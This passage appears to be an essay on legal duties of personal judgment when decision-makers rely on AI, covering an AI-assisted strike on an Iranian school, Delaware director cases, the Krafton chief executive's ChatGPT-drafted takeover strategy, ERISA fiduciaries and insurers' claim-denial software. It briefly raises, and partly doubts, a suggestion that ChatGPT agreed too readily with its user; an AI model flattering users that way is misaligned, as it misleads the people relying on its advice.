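Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. This is persuasive if Cohen's sources are right. The building was a fixed target, and the attackers chose when the war began. Suppose they had 1,000 targets and an analyst needed half an hour to compare old and new images of each. Fifty analysts could finish those 500 hours of work in a ten-hour shift. The strongest reply is that military considerations count towards feasibility, and a commander might have feared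 that delay would lose the element of surprise. But that fear would not obviously have ruled out postponing only the strikes on targets with warnings attached.

AI may have contributed indirectly to the strike even if it didn't choose the school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven cuts strike planning from hours or days to minutes. Planners can use the time saved to check targets or to add more. Semafor also notes that human reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Their agreement with the database would have been a correlated error, like that of the analyst who consults the same phone records as the system.

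A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had aimed at the school building and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base. It found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an "indiscriminate attack" (quoted in Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). Stale data could still explain the strike, since the attackers could have aimed at the building on purpose while wrongly believing that soldiers used it. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have done more to make its case convincing.

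The official inquiry should show what the commanders knew, but few people have seen its report. A general from outside Central Command submitted it in April, and the command kept it. By early July nobody had ordered the in-depth intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An official told Cohen that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review, but another source said that both could have run at the same time. Members of Congress repeatedly asked for the findings. In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). In the humanities grants case, a judge could order the government to complete its file, whereas here the military controls the evidence about how it made its own decisions.

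Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. This check might well have flagged the school in Minab. But according to Cohen, commanders went ahead despite warnings already in the databases.

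## Company directors and informed business decisions

Company directors usually have far more time to decide than a wartime commander, yet they face a less demanding legal standard. Much of this law comes from Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, courts presume that directors informed themselves before a decision, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder can defeat the presumption by proving, for example, that most of the directors had a personal stake in the decision, that they acted in bad faith, or that they were grossly negligent in gathering information. Otherwise, judges will not second-guess the decision, however much money it lost.

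The rule exists partly because shareholders want directors to take risks. Suppose a drug company can spend $10 million on a project that has a 30% chance of bringing in $50 million and otherwise brings in nothing. On average the project returns $15 million, so a shareholder with many other investments would want the company to go ahead. But the project has a 70% chance of failing, and directors who had to pay for failures themselves would turn it down.

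### Two hours to sell a company

*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is the best-known case in which directors lost this protection. Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, suggested to the financier Jay Pritzker that he buy the company for $55 a share. Van Gorkom had chosen that price by estimating how much a buyer could borrow and repay within about five years, rather than what the company was worth. He then called a board meeting for the next day, Saturday 20 September 1980, without announcing its purpose.

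The directors met for about two hours. Van Gorkom spoke for 20 minutes, and the finance chief told them that $55 was at the low end of the range of fair prices. They saw no valuation, and copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for them to study. Van Gorkom did not mention that he had proposed the price himself, and nobody asked how he had chosen it or what the finance chief's range was based on. The directors approved the sale, and Van Gorkom signed the agreement without reading it that evening, at a party for the opening of the opera season.

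The $55 price was almost 50% above the latest share price, and the directors knew the business well. Two of the five judges on the Delaware Supreme Court thought that was enough. The majority found gross negligence, because a premium over the market price does not show what a company is worth. They did not find that $55 was too low, and left the lower court to determine the company's value when assessing damages. The case then settled for about $23.5 million.

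Given a short description of the offer, a current language model would very likely have listed the questions this board did not ask, and the directors would have needed no expertise to put them to Van Gorkom. *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), describes a director who used AI in roughly this way. He gave a model news of a takeover and asked what the investor Warren Buffett and the strategy scholar Michael Porter might want to know. If Trans Union's board had instead asked a model for a 40-page valuation and left it unread, the directors could have pointed to a document but would have known no more than before.

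The ruling alarmed directors and their insurers. In 1986 Delaware began allowing companies to put a clause in their charters that frees directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care, and most large companies now have one. The clause cannot protect directors who breach their duty of loyalty, as the Delaware Department of State explains, and that duty includes acting in good faith. Shareholders can also still ask a judge to stop a badly considered merger before it closes. But directors who carelessly follow an AI system's advice on a deal will rarely pay damages themselves, so Delaware judges may have few chances to rule on how much of that advice a board may accept.

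### Relying on experts and on software

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. They may rely on outside experts too, under three conditions set out in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018). The directors must believe that the advice is within the expert's competence, the expert must have been selected with reasonable care, and the reliance must be in good faith. The belief about competence must also be reasonable, and Langenbucher notes that courts review both competence and selection strictly, without applying the business judgment rule. US pension law has a similar three-part test.

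Trans Union's directors argued in their defence that they had relied on what they heard at the meeting. The court rejected this because Van Gorkom had not read the agreement he was describing and the finance chief had not valued the company. Directors may trust a report, but they need some reason to think it is based on actual work.

The statute covers advice from "any other person" with professional or expert competence. Delaware's general definition of a person includes companies and individuals but does not mention software. A judge could still interpret "person" to include software, but the rest of the clause seems to describe someone a company appoints or hires, and it would be odd to apply it to a program that nobody can sue or discipline for bad advice.

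A board can still bring AI output under the section indirectly. Directors are relying on an officer if the finance chief runs a model, checks the result and presents it as her own report, and on an outside firm if they hire one that uses AI to value the company. An AI summary saved in the company's files could arguably count as one of its records, though a judge would probably not let directors protect themselves by saving a chatbot's answer. The hardest case to fit under the section is a director who privately asks a general-purpose chatbot whether $55 is a fair price for Trans Union, because the chatbot's maker, though a legal person, has not offered an opinion on the company.

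If software is not a "person", directors who rely on it lose only the extra protection of section 141(e). The business judgment rule still applies, and a shareholder still has to prove gross negligence. For example, a board might test a pricing model on 200 past takeovers and find that it came within 10% of the final price in 180 of them. That board would have informed itself reasonably well whether or not the statute covers the model, so it would need the statute's protection less than a board that did no testing.

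German law expects more of directors who take advice. Langenbucher describes a company whose management board raised capital by a method that a lawyer on its supervisory board had suggested and his firm had worked on. The method turned out to be illegal, and Germany's highest civil court refused to excuse the managers for trusting him. The court held that they should have checked whether his advice was plausible given their own knowledge and experience. A director can check a language model's legal advice in much the same way, by asking for its sources and reading the important ones. A forecast from a black-box model is harder to check. Langenbucher points out that a director may suspect the data is biased but be unable to tell whether the bias would change the prediction.

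### Whether a board must use AI

Other scholars worry about boards that use too little AI. Helleringer and Möslein (2025) argue in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* that directors who decide without it may no longer count as reasonably informed, and so may lose the protection of the business judgment rule. As the tools become cheaper and more accurate, directors will find it harder to justify doing without them. Courts might even expect boards to use AI to correct their own biases. In the 2026 lecture *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, Chief Justice Bell of New South Wales notes that the Australian scholar Andrew Godwin had concluded in 2023 that directors broadly have a duty to use AI.

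This duty would probably be weaker than it sounds. Helleringer and Möslein accept that a board may weigh the cost of more information against its benefits, and they quote a 1989 Delaware ruling that treats how much information to gather as a business judgment. A board that did without AI would therefore lose only if the omission was grossly negligent. A shareholder could plausibly prove gross negligence if a $50 AI check would have caught an arithmetical error in a billion-dollar deal. Proving it would be much harder if the board had a competent human valuation and declined to get a second one from a model.

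Their evidence that AI makes companies better informed is also weak. They cite a 189% increase in sales that Coca-Cola reported after using AI and data analysis in its marketing. The figure cannot refer to total sales, which did not grow that much, and it concerns advertising, which boards mostly leave to others.

Helleringer and Möslein would allow for intuition where past data is a poor guide, such as when an unprecedented political crisis disrupts a company's suppliers. That seems right, but they make the same argument about hiring executives, because predictions leave 70% of the variation in performance unexplained. A prediction that explains the other 30% has a correlation of √0.30, or about 0.55, with actual performance. Directors should prefer their own intuition only if it predicts performance better than that, and should combine the two only if intuition adds information the prediction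 lacks.

### Judgment and abdication

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, question whether courts should defer to AI-assisted board decisions under the business judgment rule. In their view, deference makes sense because directors make the decisions themselves, even when they are wrong. If an opaque system in effect chooses and the directors neither understand nor question it, the rule protects "not discretion, but abdication". They would keep the rule for boards that can show they supervised the system, for example with records of their discussions and of times they disagreed with it.

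Part of the case for deferring to directors is the same whoever suggested the decision. A judge knows no more about where to build a factory when the idea came from a model than when it came from a consultant, and shareholders want risk-taking in either case. The Delaware Supreme Court noted in *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984) that the business judgment rule has no role where directors have abdicated their functions, but abdication is hard to prove because a board that votes on a resolution looks as if it has made a decision.

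Montagnani and Passador know that records can mislead, and they borrow the phrase "rituals of verification" from the accounting scholar Michael Power to warn that paperwork can replace judgment. Yet several of their own suggestions would add paperwork that a board could produce without thinking any harder.

Their comparison with conflicted human advisers is more useful. In the *Del Monte* case (2011), a Delaware judge faulted directors for relying on financial advisers with a conflict of interest without questioning them properly. A board should be equally wary of a valuation tool from a bank that earns a fee only if the deal closes. The comparison fits a general-purpose model less well, since its developer usually has no stake in a particular merger. Like Helleringer and Möslein, Montagnani and Passador think that directors may breach their duty by not adopting AI. Directors could therefore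 go wrong by ignoring a good tool or by following its output unthinkingly.

Langenbucher would make the duty depend on the type of decision and on how much of the decision's core the board hands over to AI. If AI predicts that a new antibiotic will work, the board can treat the chance of error as an ordinary business risk, price it and go ahead. She has no doubt that this decision is still the board's own. She is less sure about a board that fills a vacant seat with the candidate AI recommends despite its members' unease about the person. How they respond to that unease seems to matter, because a board that discusses it and then decides to trust a well-tested system has exercised judgment about the system, even if not about the candidate.

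### Reading the board papers

Australian judges have been more explicit that directors must do some of the work themselves. The Centro case, *ASIC v Healey* (2011), concerned a shopping-centre group whose directors approved accounts that classed roughly A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Management and the auditors had missed the error, but Justice Middleton of the Federal Court still held that the directors had breached their duty. They had to approve the accounts, and they knew enough about the group's debts to have noticed the mistake if they had read the accounts carefully. An AI tool that compared the accounts with the loan agreements might well have caught the error, but on Middleton's reasoning, directors who ordered that check would still have had to read the accounts.

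Another Federal Court judge, Justice Lee, discussed AI directly in *ASIC v Bekier* (March 2026). Star Entertainment, a casino company, had let customers gamble with Chinese payment cards, which the card company prohibited, and someone at Star had made misleading statements to its bank about this. ASIC (2026), the corporate regulator, says customers obtained over A$900 million with the cards. Star's chief executive and general counsel lost the case, and in June the court fined them A$700,000 and A$400,000 and banned them from managing companies for six and seven years, respectively (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026).

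The non-executive directors won. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that they were entitled to rely on those two executives to raise serious risks, and that some of the relevant information was buried in appendices to the board papers. Lee still criticised the directors' complaint that they had too much to read, quoting Middleton's remark in the Centro case that "a board can control the information it receives" (reported by Mondaq).

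AI use was not at issue in the case, so Lee's comments on it do not bind later judges. He found "nothing objectionable" in AI tools that help with board materials, according to the Institute of Directors' *AI in the boardroom* (2026). But he said the directors' duty of care is personal and requires "informed human judgment" (quoted in Johnson Winter Slattery, 2026). This is about as clear a statement as any court has made that company directors must use their own judgment.

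AI could weaken the defence that worked for Star's directors. If a tool can search 700 pages in seconds for signs of misconduct, a future judge may be less willing to excuse directors who missed them in an appendix. But an AI summary can omit those signs, and a director who read only the summary might know less than one who had skimmed the papers.

Many directors already use AI informally to prepare for meetings, as Lee observed. Few companies seem to have published guidance on how directors should use it. Bell's researchers found in April 2026 that none of 21 leading Australian listed companies mentioned generative AI in its published board charter.

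### Warnings that software never raises

Directors must also monitor the company between decisions. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Pierluigi Matera sets out Delaware's test, from the *Caremark* case (1996). Directors are liable if they fail to set up any system for reporting problems, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. Shareholders must prove bad faith, so these claims usually fail. But bad faith breaches the duty of loyalty, and the charter clause that protects careless directors does not cover it.

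Courts look more closely at risks that are central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell had killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim go ahead because, on the facts alleged, the board had no process of its own for monitoring food safety.

Many companies now use AI to look for fraud and other misconduct, so software partly determines which problems the board hears about. Matera argues that this changes the evidence in a *Caremark* case but not the legal standard. Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that the software never raised, but they might ignore signs that the software is failing. Suppose the number of alerts a bank's system raises about possible money laundering drops from 400 a month to 40, while customers make as many transfers as before. A board that learns of the drop and does nothing may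 be acting in bad faith. Matera also thinks directors must make a good-faith effort to see that someone tests and reviews the system, so they can't safely avoid the problem by never asking for the figures.

### A chief executive's chatbot

A Delaware case from 2026 shows in detail how a chief executive used a chatbot. In 2021 the South Korean games publisher Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater survival game *Subnautica*. It paid $500 million and promised up to $250 million more, depending on the studio's revenue. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, so it would owe the full $250 million if revenue reached about $150 million. Krafton also agreed to leave three of the studio's leaders in operational control and to fire them only for specified kinds of serious misconduct.

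In May 2025 Krafton's finance team forecast that a new *Subnautica* game would trigger a payment of about $192 million. According to *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), a colleague warned Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, that firing the leaders would probably not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which answered that the payment would be difficult to cancel. As he continued to consult it, ChatGPT suggested a task force and later drafted a strategy in case Krafton could not negotiate a deal. The strategy included repeating that Krafton's priority was quality and fans' trust, locking down the publishing rights, and preparing material for a legal defence.

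Krafton followed most of these recommendations. It posted a message to fans on the studio's website and stopped the studio from publishing on Steam, the main online store for its games. On 1 July it sent the three leaders termination letters. Its only stated reason was their plan to release the new game too early.

By the time of the trial, Krafton had dropped that reason and argued instead that the studio's two founders had secretly given up making games and that all three leaders had downloaded confidential files. The judge, Will, found that both reasons were pretexts. Krafton had known about the founders' smaller roles and accepted them, and the leaders had taken the files to protect the studio's work and then returned them. Will reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the deadline for earning the extra payment, leaving any damages for a later phase.

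This was a contract case, so Will did not decide whether Kim had informed himself adequately or breached any duty to Krafton. Kim had written in a message that a director who was a "pushover" would breach their fiduciary duty.

Krafton would probably have lost even without the evidence about ChatGPT. The contract allowed it to fire the leaders only for something as serious as intentional dishonesty, and Krafton's own messages showed that it had known about the founders' roles. But the strategy document helped to show that Krafton was planning to take control and preparing a legal defence weeks before it gave the leaders any reason for firing them.

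Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant chats. The strategy survived because he had sent it to a colleague. If he had discussed his options with a lawyer instead, legal privilege would normally have kept the conversation secret. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that an executive's chats with an AI tool may have no such protection unless they involve a lawyer's advice, so an opponent may be able to obtain them.

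Bell quotes a law firm's suggestion that the case may illustrate AI models' tendency to agree too readily with users. The judgment only partly supports this. ChatGPT's first reported answer was unwelcome and matched the colleague's warning. When Kim later asked for a takeover plan, ChatGPT helped with it, as a human strategist might have done.

Chat logs could also help a careful director. If one of Trans Union's directors had asked a model what was missing from Van Gorkom's talk and then asked him about it, the log would be good evidence that she had tried to inform herself. The messages in Kim's case, by contrast, show that he heard the main objection from both a colleague and ChatGPT and went ahead anyway.

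## Prudence of trustees and pension fiduciaries

Pension law is stricter than Delaware corporate law, under which directors are seldom liable for carelessness short of gross negligence. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) covers most retirement and health plans that private employers in the United States offer. It requires the people who run a plan to act with the care, skill, prudence and diligence of someone familiar with such matters, so a person without that experience can breach the duty even when they act honestly and do their best.

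### A sound process and a mediocre fund

Employees of Quest Diagnostics, a laboratory testing company, choose their 401(k) investments from a menu that a committee has picked. Some sued because the committee had kept two disappointing options: a set of Fidelity target-date funds, which move savers into safer assets as retirement approaches, and an Invesco property fund. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the company in *In re Quest Diagnostics ERISA Litigation* (Bibas, 2026) because the law is "mostly concerned with process, not outcomes".

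The committee had investigated, compared, decided, monitored and kept records. It met every quarter and hired the consultancy Mercer. In 2016 it had Mercer compare the Fidelity funds with rival ones, and it also questioned Fidelity. It kept funds that held more shares than before because Quest's employees tended to leave their savings invested after retiring, which meant a market fall near retirement would hurt them less. It put the Invesco fund on a watch list in 2017 and reconsidered both options in 2019.

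Bibas asked whether the committee had reviewed its adviser's data and sought more where necessary, whether it had understood the basis for the advice, and whether its process was otherwise reasonable. The employees complained that the committee had not followed up properly on Mercer's suggestion to consider better funds. Bibas replied that following Mercer blindly might itself have been a breach. The same must be true of blindly following an AI system.

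However, the court did not look very hard for signs of inattention. A Fidelity representative had written in an email that the committee typically didn't review his materials, and two members could not remember the details of Mercer's method when lawyers questioned them six to eight years later. Bibas considered the email too little evidence to justify a trial and thought the forgetfulness was natural. The committee as a whole needed to have understood the method at the time. A committee could probably meet that standard with an AI tool if a few members studied it properly and explained it to the others.

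In *Tibble v. Edison* (2015), the Supreme Court held that fiduciaries have a continuing duty to review investments and remove imprudent ones, as Bloomberg Government's *Courts Scrutinize ERISA Fiduciary Process* (2026) explains. In *Hughes v. Northwestern University* (2022), lower courts had dismissed a complaint about expensive funds partly because the menu also included cheaper ones. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning because offering good options does not excuse keeping imprudent ones. Software is well suited to ongoing review because it can compare every fund's fees with the alternatives each week, while a committee may meet four times a year. But if nobody reads the software's alerts, they would be useful evidence for plaintiffs suing the fiduciaries.

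Records matter because a case may reach court years after the decision. Bloomberg Government's *How Will AI Shock Retirement Plans and Their Fiduciaries?* (2026) reports a law firm's advice to prepare committee minutes by hand, because AI-generated minutes may contain errors and opponents may be able to obtain them. The second risk also applies to minutes prepared by hand. A better reason for the advice is that writing the minutes requires a person to work out why the committee decided as it did.

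### A valuation nobody questioned

In 1974 an employee share plan bought about 40% of Pacific Architects and Engineers from its president, Edward Shay, for $10.67 a share. In 1988 two executives who worked for Shay and helped run the plan had it sell the shares back to him for $14.40 each. The plan had earned 2.2% a year on the shares while the company profited from a steep rise in Japanese property prices.

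The accounting firm Arthur Young had set the $14.40 price. Pacific's net assets came to about $83 a share. Arthur Young took 60% off the company's half of a Japanese property venture, a further 40–50% off the total because the plan held only a minority of the shares, and then half of the rest because the shares were hard to sell. In millions of dollars, and with a 40% minority discount, the sum is roughly:

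(60.0 × 0.4 + 18.2 + 5.3) × 0.6 × 0.5 = 14.2

With about a million shares, that is close to the price Shay paid. But Arthur Young's report put the usual minority discount at about 29% and the usual discount for hard-to-sell shares at 30–35%, and six months earlier the firm had discounted the Japanese venture by only 40%. With those figures, the same calculation gives about $28 to $30 a share. The earlier valuation had also arrived at $14.40, even though one of the main inputs changed a great deal between the two valuations.

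In *Howard v. Shay*, Farris (1996) held for the majority of a federal appeals court that fiduciaries had failed to show they acted prudently in relying on a valuation. They had agreed to accept it before they saw it, and they completed the sale a day after it arrived. A fiduciary who relies on an expert must investigate the expert's qualifications, supply complete and accurate information, and make sure that relying on the advice is reasonably justified. This means making an honest effort to read the valuation, understand it and question whatever doesn't make sense. If doubts remain, a second firm should review it. The fiduciaries might have asked why the valuation used the volatility of Japanese property three times to justify a bigger discount.

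Judge O'Scannlain dissented, arguing that people hire experts because they cannot do the work themselves, so choosing the expert carefully and providing full information should be enough. This objection is weaker now that a language model can suggest questions for a layperson to ask the valuer. The majority's rule was easier to justify on these facts because the fiduciaries had a conflict of interest and so had to prove that they had acted properly. The Quest committee had no such conflict, but Bibas still expected it to understand the advice it received.

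### An AI tool recommends a fund

Suppose a 401(k) plan has $40 million in Fund A, which charges 0.70% a year. An AI investment tool recommends replacing it with Fund B, which charges 0.45% and, by the tool's forecast, would earn more. The lower fee alone would save $100,000 a year.

The committee first checks the tool's qualifications. The vendor reports that 70% of its picks would have beaten their benchmarks over the past decade, but the developers may have trained the model on data from those same years. Since launch, 11 of the tool's 20 recommendations have beaten their benchmarks. Someone choosing by coin toss would do at least that well about 41% of the time, so the committee has little reason to trust the tool's forecasts. It can still use the fee comparison, because anyone can check the fees against the funds' documents.

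The tool calculated correctly from the published fees, but the committee had left out the most important fact, which was that this plan is large enough to qualify for a cheaper class of shares in Fund A, at 0.40%. Switching to those shares would save $120,000 a year, more than the recommended change would, and keep the savers in the same fund.

Finally, the committee must decide whether relying on the tool is justified. It reads the explanation and finds that the forecast rests on three years of returns. It asks for the comparison over ten years, and Fund B's advantage disappears. It also asks whether Fund B's manager pays the vendor. If the tool cannot explain its forecasts, the committee's reliance on it is much harder to justify. National Law Review's *Harnessing AI Under ERISA* (2025) warns that reliance on black-box systems could breach the duty of prudence. A long record of accurate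 forecasts might answer that concern, but 20 recommendations are far too few.

Farris pointed out that a dishonest fiduciary can influence an expert's answer by choosing which expert to hire or what the expert sees. At least one accounting firm had balked at the conditions for valuing Pacific. An AI tool is less likely to refuse, and a committee can change the assumptions and run it 15 times at almost no cost. The committee should keep a record of every run, because the one it shows a court may be the only one that favoured Fund B.

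### When a bad process costs nothing

When the tobacco company RJR and the food company Nabisco separated in 1999, RJR's retirement plan was left with two funds that held only Nabisco shares, and the people running the plan decided to sell them. According to Steptoe's *Coulda, Woulda, Shoulda*, a trial court found their analysis hasty and superficial but excused them from paying because a prudent fiduciary *could* have made the same decision. In *Richard Tatum v. RJR Pension Investment Committee* (2014), two of the three judges on a Fourth Circuit panel held that this was the wrong test. Once the process is shown to be imprudent and the plan has lost money, the fiduciaries must prove that a prudent fiduciary *would* have made the same decision.

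The difference between "could have" and "would have" matters when prudent fiduciaries disagree. If 30 of 100 would have sold the shares, a prudent fiduciary could have sold, but more likely than not would have kept them. If 70 would have sold, the careless fiduciaries pay nothing. RJR's fiduciaries won even under the stricter test. The trial court found that a prudent fiduciary would have sold at the same time and in the same way, given the risk of holding a single company's shares. Justia's *Tatum v. RJR Pension Investment* (2017) summarises the ruling that upheld this finding. The Third Circuit also asks whether a prudent fiduciary would have made the same decision whenever it finds a process imprudent.

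A fiduciary who copies an AI system's answer without reading it has therefore probably breached the duty, but may not owe any money. If the system recommended a cheap, diversified index fund, most prudent fiduciaries might well have chosen one too. If it recommended putting a fifth of the plan into one technology company, and the shares then fell, the fiduciary would have to defend a choice they had not thought about beforehand. There would be no claim for losses if either investment did well, and a fall in the index fund would not make choosing it a mistake. A court can still remove a fiduciary for copying the answer unread, even if the plan has lost nothing.

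Careless pension fiduciaries can avoid paying damages by proving that a careful fiduciary would have had a good reason to make the same decision. This is almost the reverse of the *Chenery* rule for government agencies. The rules differ because a court reviewing an agency can send the decision back, while a court awarding money to a pension plan has to work out how much the carelessness cost.

Fiduciaries might try to prove what a prudent person would have done by giving an AI model the information available at the time and asking for its recommendation. But if the model was trained after the event, its training data may show how the investment turned out, and telling it to ignore this is unlikely to work reliably. The test would be more convincing with a model trained before the decision.

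### Delegating to software

Trustees once had to make investment decisions themselves. Under a 1957 restatement of American trust law, they were not to delegate anything they could reasonably be expected to do personally. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model law that most states have adopted, lets a trustee delegate investment to an agent if the trustee takes reasonable care in selecting the agent, setting the terms and reviewing the agent's work. A trustee who does all this is not responsible for the agent's decisions.

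The Act does not define "agent". Palkowski argues in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* that an AI system can therefore probably be one, because courts look at how the trustee delegated and not at who or what received the task. A trustee would have to test the system, limit what it may buy and keep checking its performance.

This argument is incomplete because, as Palkowski notes, the Act also imposes a duty of reasonable care on the agent. A beneficiary who can no longer sue the trustee over the agent's mistakes can sue the agent instead. If software counted as the agent, the beneficiary might have nobody to sue. It makes more sense to treat the company that uses AI to manage the investments as the agent. A trustee who only subscribes to a program has bought a tool and stays responsible for the investments. ERISA is clearer on this point because it lets plans hand investment decisions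 to an "investment manager", which must be a registered adviser, bank or insurer that accepts its duties in writing.

Trustees should not normally let anyone else, whether a person or an AI system, decide who receives money from the trust. A system could estimate whether the trust can afford to pay for a grandchild's medical degree, but the person who created the trust chose the trustee to decide whether to pay for it.

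### The Labor Department's proposal

On 31 March 2026 the US Department of Labor proposed a rule about how fiduciaries choose the funds offered in 401(k) plans. Kilpatrick's *Beyond Alternative Assets* explains that fiduciaries would be presumed prudent if they considered six factors objectively and thoroughly: performance, fees, liquidity, valuation, benchmarks and complexity. The proposal responds to an executive order on opening these plans to investments such as private equity, but it covers almost every kind of fund. It was still a proposal on 11 August, according to Kelly and Blanco's *3rd Circuit Reinforces that ERISA Fiduciary Prudence Turns on Process* (2026).

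A language model could draft a competent page on each of the six factors in a few minutes, but the department seems to want more than paperwork. In its examples, a fiduciary who relies on an adviser's view of the right benchmark must have "read, critically reviewed, and understood" the explanation. This requires the fiduciary to exercise personal judgment, although a signed statement that someone read and understood a document is also easy to produce.

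The presumption would not fully bind judges, who could still examine whether a committee had actually followed the steps. After *Loper Bright*, they would give the department's view of the law only as much weight as its reasoning deserved. The proposal leaves detailed guidance on monitoring for later, though the department thinks much the same steps would satisfy the duty to monitor.

### Doctors, software and denied claims

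No court seems to have ruled yet on a pension committee that followed an AI system's advice. The closest cases under way are about health insurance.

Cigna's policies said that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. A lawsuit in California alleges that Cigna instead used a system called PxDx to pick out claims that did not match preset criteria, and that its doctors then rejected these claims in batches without opening the patients' files. According to the complaint, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures come from the news organisation ProPublica, whose report Cigna called "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an algorithm.

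Cigna argued that even on the plaintiffs' account, doctors had made the decisions. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language, even if Cigna had discretion to interpret the plan. Drozd had to assume that the allegations were true, so Cigna can still show that its doctors did more than push the button.

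Cigna's better argument may be that a doctor's judgment went into the criteria beforehand, because its former chief medical officer helped to develop PxDx. An Australian chief executive similarly exercises judgment in advance by approving a decision tree. If the criteria are simple enough, a doctor looking at an individual claim may have little to add. But the policies promised that a medical director would make the determinations, which most patients would take to mean that a doctor considers their claim.

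Drozd dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He allowed the claim for breach of fiduciary duty to proceed because it concerned how Cigna made its decisions and could lead to an order to change that process. A patient might therefore win a challenge to the process without proving that Cigna owed any money for the treatment. A court can order an insurer to stop using a bad process without first calculating a loss, whereas in *Tatum* a bad process could not lead to payment unless there was a loss.

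Three of the six plaintiffs could not use this argument because they lacked standing to challenge the system. Cigna presented evidence that it sends a separate letter after each PxDx denial, and these three had no such letter and offered no evidence to the contrary. By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked for a schedule that would give them until March 2027 to argue whether the case can proceed as a class action. The trial date was 30 November 2027. A similar case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

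The lawsuit against UnitedHealth does not depend on ERISA because it concerns Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. The plaintiffs say that a program called nH Predict overrode doctors' decisions about the care patients needed after leaving hospital, which UnitedHealth disputes. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the surviving claims rest on the company's promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. A promise about "clinical staff" is looser than Cigna's, since a nurse who followed the program's prediction might satisfy it.

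UnitedHealth asked to limit the early exchange of evidence to whether the program had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. A judge refused in September 2025. In March 2026, another order granted, at least in part, six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of document requests, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's). Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) reported that the case was still pending in late September.

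One of the plaintiffs' theories is that members overpaid for their insurance because of UnitedHealth's alleged misconduct. This theory would put a price on how claims are decided. If people would pay $50 a month for a plan on which clinicians decide, but only $45 for one on which software does, each member would have lost $5 a month, including those who never had a claim denied. UnitedHealth has tried to add a defence based on rates filed with regulators, and *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) objects that the company waited too long.

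Both lawsuits depend heavily on promises the insurers wrote themselves. An insurer could promise less in next year's policy, for example by stating that software may deny claims and that a doctor will review any appeal. That would not help it in every state, because the Cigna plaintiffs also rely on a California statute that, as they read it, allows only a licensed physician competent in the clinical issues to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary.

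## Informed consent and clinical judgment

The doctors in the Cigna lawsuit were deciding whether an insurer would pay for care. Doctors who treat patients owe two further duties, one concerning their own reasoning and the other concerning the patient's. Negligence law sets the standard for the doctor's work in diagnosing an illness or choosing a treatment. The law of informed consent protects the patient's reasoning when the doctor asks them to agree to the treatment. The doctor must give the patient the information needed for a good decision, but the law doesn't require the patient to make one.

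Informed consent contains a personal-judgment requirement that falls on the patient, and neither a doctor nor an AI system can meet it on the patient's behalf. The doctor's duty looks more like an analysis requirement, since certain information has to reach the patient in a usable form. Courts and legislatures disagree about whether the doctor must deliver that information in person.

### What a patient needs to know

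In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a young man with back pain had surgery without being told it could paralyse him. The D.C. Circuit held that the patient's needs, not medical custom, determine what a doctor must disclose. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding whether to have the treatment. Cohen (2020) reports in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* that roughly half of US states follow a patient-based standard like this one. The others require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor customarily would.

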